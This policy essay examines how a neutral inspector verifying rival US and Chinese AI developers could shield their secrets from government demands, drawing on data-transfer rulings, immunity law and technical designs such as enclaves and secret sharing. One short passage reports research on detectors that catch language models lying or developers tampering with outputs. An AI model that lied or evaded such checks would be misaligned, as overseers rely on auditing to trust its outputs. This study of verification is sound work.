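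The General Court dismissed Latombe's case in September 2025. He had argued that the review court was not independent because it belongs to the executive branch. PPC Land's *EU court dismisses challenge to US data privacy framework in Latombe case* reports that the judges disagreed because only the Attorney General can dismiss the review court's members, and only for cause, and because neither the Attorney General nor the intelligence agencies may improperly influence their work. The judges also decided that agencies do not need a judge's approval before collecting data in bulk if a court can review the collection afterwards.

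Later review helps a Facebook user more than an AI developer. Ordering an agency to delete a user's messages undoes most of the harm to the user, but analysts who have learned a developer's training method will still know it after the files are deleted. The review court also neither confirms nor denies that surveillance took place, so it could not help anyone find out whether A had handed over their files.

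The ruling may also be out of date. EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that the General Court judged US law as it stood when the Commission approved it. The judges therefore did not assess the April 2024 amendment that let the government send directives to many more kinds of company. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. That court has taken later developments into account before, so the appeal could depend on changes the General Court did not consider. The Commission could also suspend or repeal its approval without waiting for a court.

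### TikTok's argument about data stored abroad

The European Commission has never approved China's protections, so companies that send personal data there have to show that it will be safe. The Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025), a decision by Ireland's data regulator, examines one such attempt. TikTok said it kept European users' data on servers outside China, but it let staff of its parent group, ByteDance, open the data remotely from China. The regulator fined TikTok €530 million (about $600 million), including €485 million for the transfers and the rest for not telling users enough about them.

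TikTok's own assessment conceded that the National Intelligence Law, the Counterespionage Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the Anti-Terrorism Law all differed materially from EU standards. No judge or other independent body has to approve a demand, and the authorities tend not to publish the criteria they use to approve demands internally. They can require secrecy, and have no specific duty to tell people about surveillance once it is over.

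TikTok argued that none of this mattered, because Chinese authorities could not lawfully make anyone hand over data stored abroad. Its expert, Professor Xu Ke, wrote that some Chinese laws let the authorities judge acts committed abroad, but none lets them force an employee in Beijing to fetch data from a server in Singapore. That would infringe Singapore's sovereignty, he said, so officials would have to ask Singapore for the data.

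Xu knew of no case in which Chinese authorities had demanded data stored abroad. Clifford Chance, the firm that reviewed Huawei's legal opinion, had not seen one either. Given China's secrecy rules, this is weak evidence that no such demands were made.

If Xu is right, Chinese law is narrower than US law in this respect, since the CLOUD Act applies wherever a provider stores the data. His view would also help a Swiss attestor whose Beijing office could log in to a shared system, because an officer could not lawfully order the staff there to open U's files in Geneva.

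The regulator accepted that Xu had addressed the risk to data on foreign servers. But when an employee in Beijing opens a file stored in Singapore, a computer in Beijing has to process it, at least temporarily. Officials might be able to get the data there without anyone fetching it from abroad, and neither Xu nor TikTok had addressed that possibility. TikTok cited two dictionaries to argue that such processing was not "storage", but the regulator did not think the label mattered.

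View-only access would therefore not keep U's code out of China, even if Xu is right about the law.

One of TikTok's factual assurances was also wrong. It had said throughout the inquiry that it kept no European data on servers in China. In April 2025 it told the regulator that it had found some there in February, according to a Data Protection Commission press release (2025). TikTok said it had since deleted the data, and the regulator opened a second inquiry that July. An attestor could make the same mistake honestly, so U should ask for technical evidence of where A's systems send its files, not just a signed statement.

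TikTok lost the Irish case because it had to show that European data was safe and failed to. The decision does not establish that China took any of that data, or that Chinese law would have allowed it to. U and C could fairly place the same burden of proof on an attestor, since they have no reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

TikTok appealed, and its barrister called the concerns about Chinese compulsion "misplaced", according to The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026). The High Court upheld the findings against TikTok in June 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *The TikTok Decision* (2026), the judge held that the regulator did not have to investigate Chinese law itself and that a gap in TikTok's assessment was enough.

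But the judge also found that the regulator should have considered a third expert opinion on Chinese law. The regulator had also not explained why TikTok's newer safeguards, known as Project Clover, did not justify a different remedy. He cancelled the order to stop the transfers and told the regulator to reconsider it. A company with stronger safeguards and a more complete legal analysis might therefore still persuade the regulator to allow some remote access.

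The transfers continued during the appeal. TikTok had told the court that stopping them would cost it billions of euros, according to Mulcahy (2025), in *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission*. Ireland's Supreme Court agreed in April 2026 that the transfers could continue until the High Court ruled, RTÉ reported. The High Court had considered the risk to users limited and temporary. U could not say that about its code, because a single look might reveal a valuable method. It would also be much cheaper for A to separate its systems before it opened than afterwards.

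Japan has drawn attention to some of the same Chinese laws without judging a particular company. Since April 2022, Japanese businesses that rely on people's consent to send their data abroad have had to tell them about the destination country's data protection system. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission surveyed foreign laws to help businesses do this. Its survey of China warns that duties to cooperate with government information-gathering and rules that keep data in China could seriously affect people's rights. The survey carries less weight than the Irish decision because it describes statutes, nobody had to defend China's practice before a judge, and Japan is a US ally.

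### When Washington rejected outside inspectors

The US government has twice turned down offers to let an outsider inspect a foreign company. It had a stake in both decisions because it was trying to protect itself from a rival state.

ByteDance spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating with US officials over TikTok. It proposed that a separate US subsidiary would control American users' data, and that Oracle, a US software company, would host the data and inspect TikTok's source code. Under the proposal, the government could have shut TikTok down in the US for breaking certain terms. Oracle's job would have resembled an attestor's, since it would have examined a company's secrets and vouched for its conduct.

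US officials decided that the plan was not enough. A federal appeals court recounted in December 2024 that they objected because some American data would still go to China and ByteDance would keep influence over TikTok's US business. The source code had about two billion lines, which the government said Oracle would need three years to review, and ByteDance kept changing it. Officials also doubted they could monitor the arrangement and did not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith. TikTok complained that officials had stopped negotiating without explaining what was wrong with its final draft.

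Congress then passed a law in 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or lose access to the US market. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). According to a House report cited in the opinion, Chinese law requires ByteDance to "assist or cooperate" with intelligence work. The justices thought the government could reasonably infer that China might use ByteDance to get Americans' data, and they did not require proof that it had already done so.

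This ruling is weaker evidence of whether inspection works than the European ones are. The judges had to decide whether the law violated free speech, and they gave a lot of weight to the government's views on national security. They did not test the Oracle plan themselves. The Justice Department, which had defended the law, welcomed the ruling as a way to stop China from "weaponizing TikTok".

The objection about the size of the code would mostly not apply to an attestor. Reviewing two billion lines in three years means reading about 1.8 million lines a day, but A would need far less software and could agree not to change it between reviews. The objection about trust is harder to answer, because if US officials thought China controlled A, they would probably not accept an outside inspector's word that A was keeping U's files from Beijing.

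In January 2026, TikTok's US business passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20%. Oracle became an investor and the venture's security partner. So the US government accepted Oracle as a watchdog once ByteDance gave up majority ownership, although President Trump also wanted a deal for political reasons.

Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, offered outsiders more access than most companies do. In 2018 it began opening centres where customers and governments could examine its source code, starting with one in Zurich. It also moved the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland, and later offered to let an independent reviewer check its software updates. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department nevertheless banned it from selling its antivirus software in the US, and from updating existing customers' software after September.

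The department's reasons were that Kaspersky remained subject to Russian jurisdiction, that antivirus software has deep access to customers' computers, and that the proposed safeguards would not remove the risk. Kaspersky replied that the decision rested on geopolitics and theoretical concerns. Both could be right. The department did not need evidence that Russia had misused the software to worry that it could, but it was also judging a company from a hostile country during the war in Ukraine.

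Checking every update would have dealt with part of the problem. But antivirus companies send updates many times a day, so a reviewer would have to work very quickly or delay protection against new attacks. A could avoid this difficulty by using a fixed set of inspection tools and letting each developer examine them before a visit.

Chinese officials could use the Commerce Department's reasoning against a US attestor. US law also lets the state compel companies to help it in secret, and China would find a US attestor's promise to resist no easier to trust than the United States found Kaspersky's.

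### Whom the better procedure protects

The US system has stronger procedural safeguards overall, as the table shows.

| Safeguard | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval by a judge | Required for a warrant but not a grand jury subpoena; under Section 702, a court approves the yearly programme but not each target | No judge or independent body approves security agencies' demands |
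| Notice | Courts can forbid providers to warn customers; Section 702 directives are secret | Agencies can require secrecy and have no specific duty to tell people afterwards |
| Right to contest | The recipient can ask a court to cancel an order before obeying | The recipient can complain, or challenge a penalty for refusing |
| Published figures | The government publishes yearly estimates of Section 702 targets | No comparable figures for intelligence demands are known |
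| Protection for foreigners | Section 702 allows targeting of foreigners abroad but not Americans; Chinese citizens in China cannot use the review court | Foreigners have complaint rights on paper, but data regulators do not oversee the security agencies |

These advantages would reassure U more than C, because Section 702 prohibits targeting American engineers but not C's engineer in Hangzhou. C could not learn from the government's yearly figures whether that engineer was a target.

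TikTok's assessment noted that Chinese data protection law also covers foreigners, and cited cases in which Chinese courts had protected their personal information. On paper, then, Chinese law distinguishes less between citizens and foreigners than Section 702 does. This would give U little comfort, because the safeguards against Chinese security agencies are weak for everyone.

Extending every US safeguard to C would help, but it would not solve the problem. A judge who reviews an intelligence demand asks whether it meets the requirements of US law, and those requirements exist to serve American interests. A request for a leading Chinese developer's training logs could be lawful, carefully written and useful to US national security, and a conscientious judge might approve it for those reasons. Better procedure would protect C from careless or abusive demands, but not from well-justified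 ones, which C has most reason to fear.

The same would be true for U if China introduced independent judges and published statistics. U would have less reason to worry about a corrupt officer selling its code, but a Chinese court could still decide that China's security required inspecting it.

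## Can location, ownership or legal immunity put an attestor out of reach?

Better procedure would not stop a state from making a well-justified demand, so an attestor might try to leave that state's jurisdiction. Technology companies have been trying this for years. *The National Security Internet* (Chander 2026) describes a growing requirement for "immunity from foreign jurisdiction", under which a supplier must not be subject to any other state's orders. France's cybersecurity agency imposes it on cloud companies that serve government agencies and operators of vital services. Governments used to ask only for local servers. Many now also want a local company to run them, because a foreign company's home state can give it orders wherever its servers are.

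### Moving abroad

Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Chinese officials said they would review the sale and noted that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. In March 2026 they summoned two Singapore-based founders to a meeting in Beijing, then barred them from leaving China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). China blocked the sale in April. By August it had forced Manus to cancel the deal, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

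The Manus case is an imperfect comparison, because China wanted to stop a sale rather than get anyone's files, and Manus, which began in Beijing, had more ties to China than an attestor founded in Geneva would. But the officials did not need power over the Singapore office, because they had power over two people who came when summoned. They would have the same power over anyone A sent to inspect C, wherever A was based, and could still pressure staff through relatives in China.

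The US can often reach an attestor abroad through its suppliers. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French permission. He answered, "No, I cannot guarantee it", as translated in PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. Microsoft had already promised by contract to keep European customers' data inside the EU.

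Carniaux said Microsoft could refuse unfounded US requests but had to obey valid ones, and needed US permission to warn the customer, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. He added that no such transfer had ever happened. The French Senate's *L’urgence d’agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, which summarises the inquiry, recommended that public cloud contracts exclude suppliers subject to such foreign laws.

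At a second French inquiry's hearing in May 2026, members repeatedly asked Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, whether the company would have to hand over data once a judge had upheld a US order (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She did not answer yes or no. She said that Microsoft contests such orders in court and had never handed over a European public body's data, but that there had been one case involving a private company in three years. A would be a private customer, so that case is more relevant to it than Microsoft's record with public bodies. A Google representative said that US rules allow the company to publish the number of intelligence demands only as a broad range, such as 0 to 500, and that its French staff knew nothing more precise.

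A could use American software without an American operator. Microsoft supplies technology to Bleu, a French cloud company set up by Orange and Capgemini, and Google supplies S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls. Both US companies told the Assemblée nationale that they had no control over these services. If that is true, a US order to Microsoft or Google should not produce A's files. The French Senate objected that the American suppliers could still cut off the technology. That should worry A less than disclosure, because A could recover from a few weeks without a file server, but nobody could make C's training code secret again.

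Another option is a data trustee, a separate company that controls access to the files. Chander describes how Deutsche Telekom held this role for Microsoft's German customers. Microsoft could not see their data unless Deutsche Telekom or the customer allowed it. The companies ended the arrangement in 2018 because of high prices and technical problems. In China, a state-owned company runs the servers that hold Apple's Chinese customers' data, and security experts and Apple engineers have said that Apple can do little to stop the government from getting the data. A trustee moves the files from one state's power to another's, so A would need one outside both countries.

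Wherever an attestor moves, it also comes under the host state's laws, and the host state can share what it gets with other states. When SWIFT began keeping European messages only in Europe, an EU-US agreement gave the US access to that data within months.

U and C should also find out who owns and funds A. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. In 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged its machines. If A were a foundation, no shareholders could give it orders, but a government that supplied half its budget could threaten to stop paying. U and C could reduce this risk by paying equal shares of A's budget several years in advance.

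A could try to earn trust by fighting orders in public. Chander notes that in 2006 Google persuaded a court to reject a US subpoena for its users' search queries as too broad, while several competitors seem to have complied. But Twitter lost a case in which it sought to publish more detail about the national security letters it had received. A could therefore prove that it had resisted some demands, but not that it had resisted all of them.

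Relocating mostly helps A back its promise that no state can force it to disclose secrets, and it helps only against a state that has no power over A's people, suppliers or money. It helps less with A's promise to tell the developers about demands, because A still wouldn't know if its email provider received a secret order.

### One inspector for each developer

U and C could use separate attestors. A US body would inspect only U, a Chinese body would inspect only C, and each would send the other side only its verdict. China could not then order the Chinese body to hand over U's code, because that body would not have it. This arrangement protects against forced disclosure to the rival state better than relocating a shared attestor does, though either state could still spy on the other's inspector.

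Twin bodies would also make the FRONTIER Act less of a problem, because a licensed verifier that inspected only U would have none of C's information to share with the US government.

The difficulty is that U would have reason to doubt a Chinese inspector who cleared C. The Chinese laws that threaten U's files in a Beijing attestor would also let officials take the Chinese body's signing key or put pressure on its director. As an invented example, suppose U thinks there is a 30% chance that C is cheating, and that an honest inspector misses 10% of cheats and never accuses an innocent developer. If an honest inspector clears C, U should lower its estimate to about 4%. If U also thinks there is a 50% chance that the Chinese government would make the inspector clear a cheating C, it should lower its estimate only to about 19%. C would have the same reason to doubt a US inspector who cleared U.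 Either side could more readily believe an inspector who accused its own country's developer.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the opposite trade-off in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft agreement, a coalition led by the US and China would restrict AI training. Because the draft assumes very little trust between the parties, it requires that each be able to check compliance to its own satisfaction. It supports separate American and Chinese verification efforts, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could leak sensitive information.

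Argentina and Brazil have used a middle course since the early 1990s. Their joint nuclear agency sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. Twin AI inspectors could likewise admit observers from the other country. A Chinese observer who had read U's code could face questions about it at home, so the observers should watch only the steps an inspector could most easily fake, such as the random choice of which training segments to re-run. That would make the verdict more believable without showing the rival any code.

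### Laws that protect the files

Congress could forbid US agencies to demand A's files at all. The closest model is the census law. Officials may use people's answers only for statistics and can go to prison for disclosing them. The law also protects the copies that businesses keep of their own answers, a rule Congress added after the Supreme Court decided in 1961 that a regulator could demand a paper company's copies. A law for attestors would need a similar rule, because U and C might keep copies of A's notes.

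The law on chemical weapons inspections covers material more like A's. The US belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that lets international inspectors into chemical plants, including private ones. The U.S. Code exempts confidential business information obtained in these inspections from public records requests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Confidential Business Information* counts research, patent and personnel data as such information. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 22, §6744*, US officials and employees of the treaty's inspectorate can go to prison for up to five years if they wilfully disclose protected information.

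But CustomsMobile's *Confidentiality of information* lists exceptions that allow the government to give the information to Congress, use it in enforcement actions, or disclose it in the national interest. An agency normally must warn the company before a national-interest disclosure, unless a warning would conflict with national security or law enforcement needs. The law therefore protects a chemical company from competitors much better than it would protect C from the US government. The census law is a better model because it also restricts what other government agencies can get.

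### What Congress did to the census in 1942

Americans answered the 1940 census under a law that promised to keep their answers confidential. The Second War Powers Act became law on 27 March 1942, according to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Statistical Confidentiality and Human Rights*. Section 1402 explicitly set aside the confidentiality rules and let the Secretary of Commerce hand over individual records, according to the census historians Anderson and Seltzer. The Census Bureau had helped lobby for the Act, which allowed other agencies to use the records "in connection with the conduct of war", the Los Angeles Times reported in 2007.

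In August 1943, the Secret Service asked the Census Bureau for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington while investigating reported threats to the president, and the bureau provided one. According to the ACLU, the FBI and other agencies also received the information, although people had given it under a promise of confidentiality. The researchers told Fordham University that the Census Bureau broke no law because the 1942 Act permitted the disclosures.

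The public did not get proof for more than 60 years. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that the bureau had no record of releasing the names, so the researchers searched the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk and found copies of the correspondence. Section 1402 had expired in 1947, but Anderson notes that Congress left most of the other wording that allowed the release of individual records in place until 1976.

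The 1942 Act applied to answers that people had already given and could not take back. C would be in the same position if Congress protected A's files and later removed the protection. Congress would be most likely to remove it in a crisis with China, which is also when US agencies would most want C's logs. Congress made a narrower exception in 2001, when the Patriot Act let the Attorney General ask a court for confidential education survey records in terrorism investigations.

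A law still has an advantage over a promise by officials because Congress has to repeal it in public. The disclosures of 1943 were secret, but anyone could read the Act that allowed them. If A deleted C's logs every month, C could stop sending new ones as soon as a repeal bill appeared, and A would have little left by the time it passed. A law therefore supports the promise that the US cannot force A to disclose, as long as C watches Congress and A keeps files only briefly.

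Getting Congress to pass such a law would be hard, because it would protect a Chinese company's secrets from American agencies. U would have even less reason to rely on a Chinese version. China's Statistics Law already forbids officials to use identifiable survey answers for anything except statistics, but the legislature could lift that rule, as Congress did, and officials may also be following unpublished Party directives.

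### Making the attestor an international organisation

An international organisation can have stronger protection than an ordinary statute gives. Under the US International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, its archives are "inviolable", so officials may not search or seize them. Nor may officials search its other property unless it expressly waives that immunity. Its staff cannot be prosecuted or sued for their official acts.

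A would have this status only if the US took part in it under a treaty or an Act of Congress and the president designated it by executive order. The president can also limit or withdraw the immunities. When President Reagan designated the police organisation Interpol in 1983, he left out the protection for its archives, and President Obama added it in 2009. So a president could take away A's immunity faster than Congress could repeal a law, though an executive order is normally public too.

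China has accepted similar rules for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, headquartered in Beijing. The bank's founding treaty makes its archives inviolable wherever they are and whoever holds them. It also protects the bank's property from search or requisition by "executive or legislative action", so a new Chinese statute would not justify taking it. China signed a headquarters agreement with the bank in 2016 to implement these protections.

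On paper, this immunity would protect U's files in Beijing much better than anything in China's intelligence or data laws. China has strong reasons to respect the immunity of a bank that it helped to found and that has more than 100 members, but it would lose much less by violating a small attestor's immunity, particularly if nobody found out.

A could be a private organisation rather than an organisation of states. The International Committee of the Red Cross is a private Swiss association that visits prisoners and reports confidentially to the authorities holding them. Congress made it eligible for the immunities of an international organisation, and in 2005 it signed an agreement with China to open a delegation in Beijing. It is the most encouraging precedent for A because it is a private intermediary that both governments have formally agreed to host. But A would lack the Red Cross's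 special role under the Geneva Conventions and its experience of more than a century.

### How nuclear and chemical inspectors keep secrets

Immunity protects an organisation from states, but its staff could still leak secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the chemical weapons treaty, both have detailed rules about such leaks.

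The IAEA's standard agreement requires the agency to ask for no more information than it needs. The agency may share what it learns only with its board and with staff who need it for their work. A country can insist that inspectors examine especially sensitive designs on its own premises, so that the agency never takes a copy away. The country can also reject individual inspectors.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) classifies the information it receives by sensitivity, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. If someone commits a serious breach, the director-general can waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. The OPCW itself is not liable for the breach. When the US joined, it added a rule that inspectors may not send samples from American sites to foreign laboratories.

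A could adopt nearly all of these rules. The penalties support its promise not to disclose anything voluntarily. The on-site examinations support its promise that it has nothing worth taking, and they would still help if a state ignored A's immunity. Five years of secrecy is probably enough for a training log but not for the name of an employee who reported false logs.

The US and China belong to both organisations, so neither could object in principle to an international inspectorate with confidentiality rules. But as recognised nuclear powers, they offer the IAEA only certain civilian sites, and neither has opened its weapons programme to inspectors. If either government saw advanced AI as more like a weapon than a chemical plant, it might refuse such inspections.

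### What immunity leaves open

An organisation can usually waive its immunity, so a government might press A's director to consent to a search. A's charter could require both U and C to approve any waiver in writing. U and C should still be able to bring claims against A, since an immune attestor might otherwise leak their secrets without consequences. The charter could send such claims to arbitration while still protecting the archives.

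Suppliers are a bigger weakness. Even if A's immunity covers files held by its cloud company, somebody has to tell the court that the files belong to an immune organisation. A company that receives a secret order may not know that A is immune or may not want to argue the point, and it can't ask A. An immune attestor should therefore run its own servers.

Immunity also protects staff less than it protects files. Interpol's president, Meng Hongwei, disappeared on a visit to China in 2018, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison for bribery. He was also a Chinese vice-minister, and the charges concerned his conduct in China, so immunity for his Interpol work would probably not have covered them. C's government could likewise detain a Chinese member of A's staff on charges unrelated to A's work, then ask about that work during the interrogation.

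The US has other ways to punish people it cannot prosecute. Cyrielle Chatelain, who led the questioning at the Assemblée nationale, pointed out that the US has used counterterrorism legal tools to sanction judges of the International Criminal Court. Sanctions can make banks and technology companies drop a person who has broken no law in the country where the person works. If the US sanctioned A's director for refusing a demand, immunity in Geneva would not stop banks from closing the director's accounts.

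Immunity does not stop spying either. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to hide eavesdropping equipment. In 2014 the Post published details of a 2010 approval under Section 702 that allowed the NSA to collect intelligence about international bodies including the IAEA. The approval shows that US officials and the surveillance court did not treat the agency's immunity as a reason to exclude it, but does not prove that the NSA spied on nuclear inspectors.

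Finally, A would need immunity from both states. China's agreement with the Beijing bank does not bind the US, which is not a member, and an American executive order would not bind China. Each government would have to give up legal access to A's files on the other country's developer in return for the same concession. Both might consider this fair, because each has a leading AI industry to protect. But neither could easily tell whether the other was secretly breaking the agreement, so the exchange would be safer if A held few files.

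## Can an attestor be designed to have little to hand over?

Immunity depends on two governments keeping an agreement when neither can check that the other is doing so. The attestor could instead try to hold almost nothing a government would want, since an order can only force it to hand over what it has or can get.

If A's contract lets it demand copies of C's logs at any time, a US judge might decide that A controls logs it has never held. US courts differ over what "possession, custody, or control" means, and the federal circuit covering New York has one of the broadest readings (Sherer, Sterling and Yantis, 2018, *The CLOUD Act and the Warrant Canaries That (Sometimes) Live There*). The contract should let A look at the logs in C's office but give it no right to copies.

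### Leaving everything with the developer

In the simplest design, A's staff read C's logs and code on C's machines and leave with only a verdict. Harack and colleagues point out that Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms. If A later received an order, it would have the verdict, some travel records and whatever its staff remembered to hand over.

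The weakness is that C could alter its records between visits, and A would have no copy to compare them with. A can solve this by keeping a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the contents. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. If A later asks for the logs of 3 May, C has to produce a file that matches. (Guessable contents are an exception. Someone with a list of C's employees could compute the fingerprint of every name and look for a match, so A would need to add random characters to a name first.)

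*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Devices on the cables compute fingerprints of the traffic and send them to the inspector, while the developer stores the traffic. The inspector later picks some fingerprints, and the developer must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If C had misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 random records would have a 96% chance of catching it. C can watch the line to the inspector to confirm that it carries only fingerprints, and the design needs no processor that both sides trust. Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

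### Could A simply look at less?

A would also hold less if it saw less, for example by testing C's model only from outside. Goyal and colleagues measured what an auditor loses by seeing less. They trained detectors for several auditing tasks, varying each detector's size, the number of examples it had and how much of the model it could see. On two of the tasks, they scored the detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

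One task was to detect when a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question. Detectors given only the final answers scored about 0.5, no matter how many examples or how much computing power they had. They improved only when they had access to the model's internal calculations. The test used small models built for the experiment, but an attestor between rivals has to watch for this kind of cheating.

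Another task was to detect lies by large language models. Detectors trained on 3,000 examples, with access only to text and word probabilities, averaged 0.90. With access to one internal layer, they averaged 0.92 after training on just 100 examples and 0.98 after training on 3,000. Adding more layers made almost no difference. A may therefore need access to some of a model's internals, but not all of them. Even the best-equipped detectors averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, so U shouldn't rely too heavily on a clean result.

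So A can't protect C's secrets just by staying outside. It needs a way to give its tests access to a lot of information while keeping very little itself.

### Deleting what A has to take

Some checks are hard to do on C's own machines. If A re-runs part of C's training to see whether C falsified the logs, it needs hardware that C can't rig, so some code and data must leave C's office. A can delete them quickly. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might need to keep data for checks for only a few days if nothing looks wrong, and A could follow the same rule. If C sent a similar amount every day, the state could order A to hand over only 5 days of material instead of 90.

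A legal duty to preserve records overrides a policy of deleting them. In the US, a body that reasonably expects a lawsuit has to keep the relevant files, and destroying records to obstruct an investigation can be a crime even before the investigation starts. Courts can also order a body to stop deleting records. In May 2025 a New York judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers suing it over copyright might need them. A lawsuit over U's training methods could likewise stop A from deleting U's files, and if A kept both developers' files together, it might have to keep C's too.

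The worst case is that A has a duty to preserve the logs and a nondisclosure order stops it from telling C. C would keep sending logs, assuming A was deleting the old ones, and A would accumulate them. C could limit the damage by encrypting each batch with a new key, which it gives A's machines for the check and then withdraws. But this works only if A's machines can't keep a copy of the key, and a judge might still blame A for letting evidence become unreadable.

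### A computer that neither side can read

Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a neutral country that both sides inspect, guard and monitor. It would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers from both sides check the building and the machines, then keep watching them.
2. C sends in its logs, code or model in encrypted form, and A sends in its tests.
3. Both sides approve the program that will compare them.
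4. The program runs, releases a yes or no, and the machines erase everything else.

In Baker and colleagues' design, the inspected developer controls the exits and every line of communication because it worries about leaks. The inspector worries about rigged results, so it supplies and guards the chips.

The machines might use secure enclaves, protected areas that encrypt whatever the chip is working on so even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also uses a key installed at the factory to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side compares this with the fingerprint of the program it approved, and sends its data only if the two match.

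In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe the first use of this method to test one organisation's proprietary model with another's secret questions. They put Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with unpublished questions from MLCommons, a benchmarking group. This was meant to keep the questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI, the auditing institute that ran the test. They ran another test with Singapore's AI safety institute. The main bottleneck was getting people to settle the legal agreements and review the code.

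The pilot is encouraging, but it was a test among partners. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and accepted that. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, and C would hardly accept that arrangement from a US company. AVERI's staff also decrypted and graded the model's answers, so the enclave released much more than a yes or no. An attestor should do the grading inside the enclave, because answers about biological weapons are among the things it least wants to hold.

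The size of training runs is another problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves suit limited checks on a single chip better than full training runs, at least until the protection works reliably across whole clusters. A could still use an enclave to test a small model or re-run a short segment of training.

The host state can always seize the building. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines on its own. They also note that the protection on one generation of NVIDIA chips was not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Both sides would also have to trust the chip's maker.

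### Proving it without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would remove the need for a shared computer. C could publish fingerprints of its logs, then prove that the chip-hours in those logs add up to less than the limit. A could check the proof without learning the total, and could hand it to any government that asked.

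The proof would cover only the logs behind the fingerprints. If C had invented those logs, it could still give a valid proof about them, so A would also need evidence from the chips or the cables. Proving that a whole training run happened as described is also far harder than proving a sum. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that the method required enormous amounts of computation, was impractical at scale, and might be unable to answer most questions about AI rules, though dramatic progress could make it the best option.

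### How much of this is ready?

Harack and colleagues thought that rules about computation in data centres could not be verified in 2025 but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. They wrote that work on building a neutral data centre could start at once, but that some of its security problems had no publicly known robust solution. Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computing "a tall order" and expected most methods to need years of research, though they thought physical inspections could often substitute for the missing technology. Baker and colleagues considered interviews and whistleblower programmes the most ready methods, and expected that developers could get round the technical ones until research advanced.

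The methods A could use soonest pose a problem for confidentiality because they rely on people, whom a state can question. The 2026 pilot shows that enclaves are no longer just theoretical, but an attestor that opened next year would still depend mostly on inspectors reading material in C's office.

### Splitting the key

A may have to keep a few files, such as the evidence behind a finding that C disputes. A could encrypt them, divide the key among several independent people and destroy its own copy of the key.

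The usual method is secret sharing. If A wants any three holders to be able to recover the key *k*, it picks random numbers *a* and *b*, draws the curve *y* = *k* + *ax* + *bx*², and gives each holder one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve and therefore *k*. Two points fit some curve for every possible value of *k*, so two holders together learn nothing. (Real systems do this with a kind of clock arithmetic, but the idea is the same.)

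Suppose there are five shares: two in the US, two in China and one in Switzerland. It takes three to open a file. The US can seize the two shares on its territory, but that isn't enough to open anything. It can't block access either, because the other three holders can still open the file. The same is true of China.

Suppose the Swiss holder flies to Washington and receives a subpoena. The US then has three shares and can read the file. A could prevent this by requiring four shares, but then either state could lock everyone out by withholding its two shares.

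| Shares needed | A state reaches its own two | It also reaches the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Can't open the file, can't block it | Can open it, can block it |
| Four | Can't open it, can block it | Can't open it, can block it |

Let *n* be the number of shares, *t* the number needed to open the file and *s* the most that any one state can reach. A state can't open the file if *s* < *t*, and it can't block the others if they still have enough shares without it (*n* − *s* ≥ *t*). Both conditions hold when *s* < *t* ≤ *n* − *s*, which is possible only if *s* is less than half of *n*. So A can protect itself against both dangers only if no state can reach half of the shares.

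A could do this by adding two more holders in other countries. If there were seven shares and any four could open the file, a state that reached its own two holders and one of the three outside would be one share short, and the remaining four holders could still open the file.

Working out which shares a state can reach is harder than the algebra. The US might reach a share held in Geneva if the holder stores it with a US cloud company, and China might reach it if the holder has parents in Shanghai. The holders must also be free to refuse A, because if A can order them to return their shares, a US court might decide that A controls the whole key. Opening a file gives somebody a readable copy, so the holders should open files inside the shared data centre if one exists.

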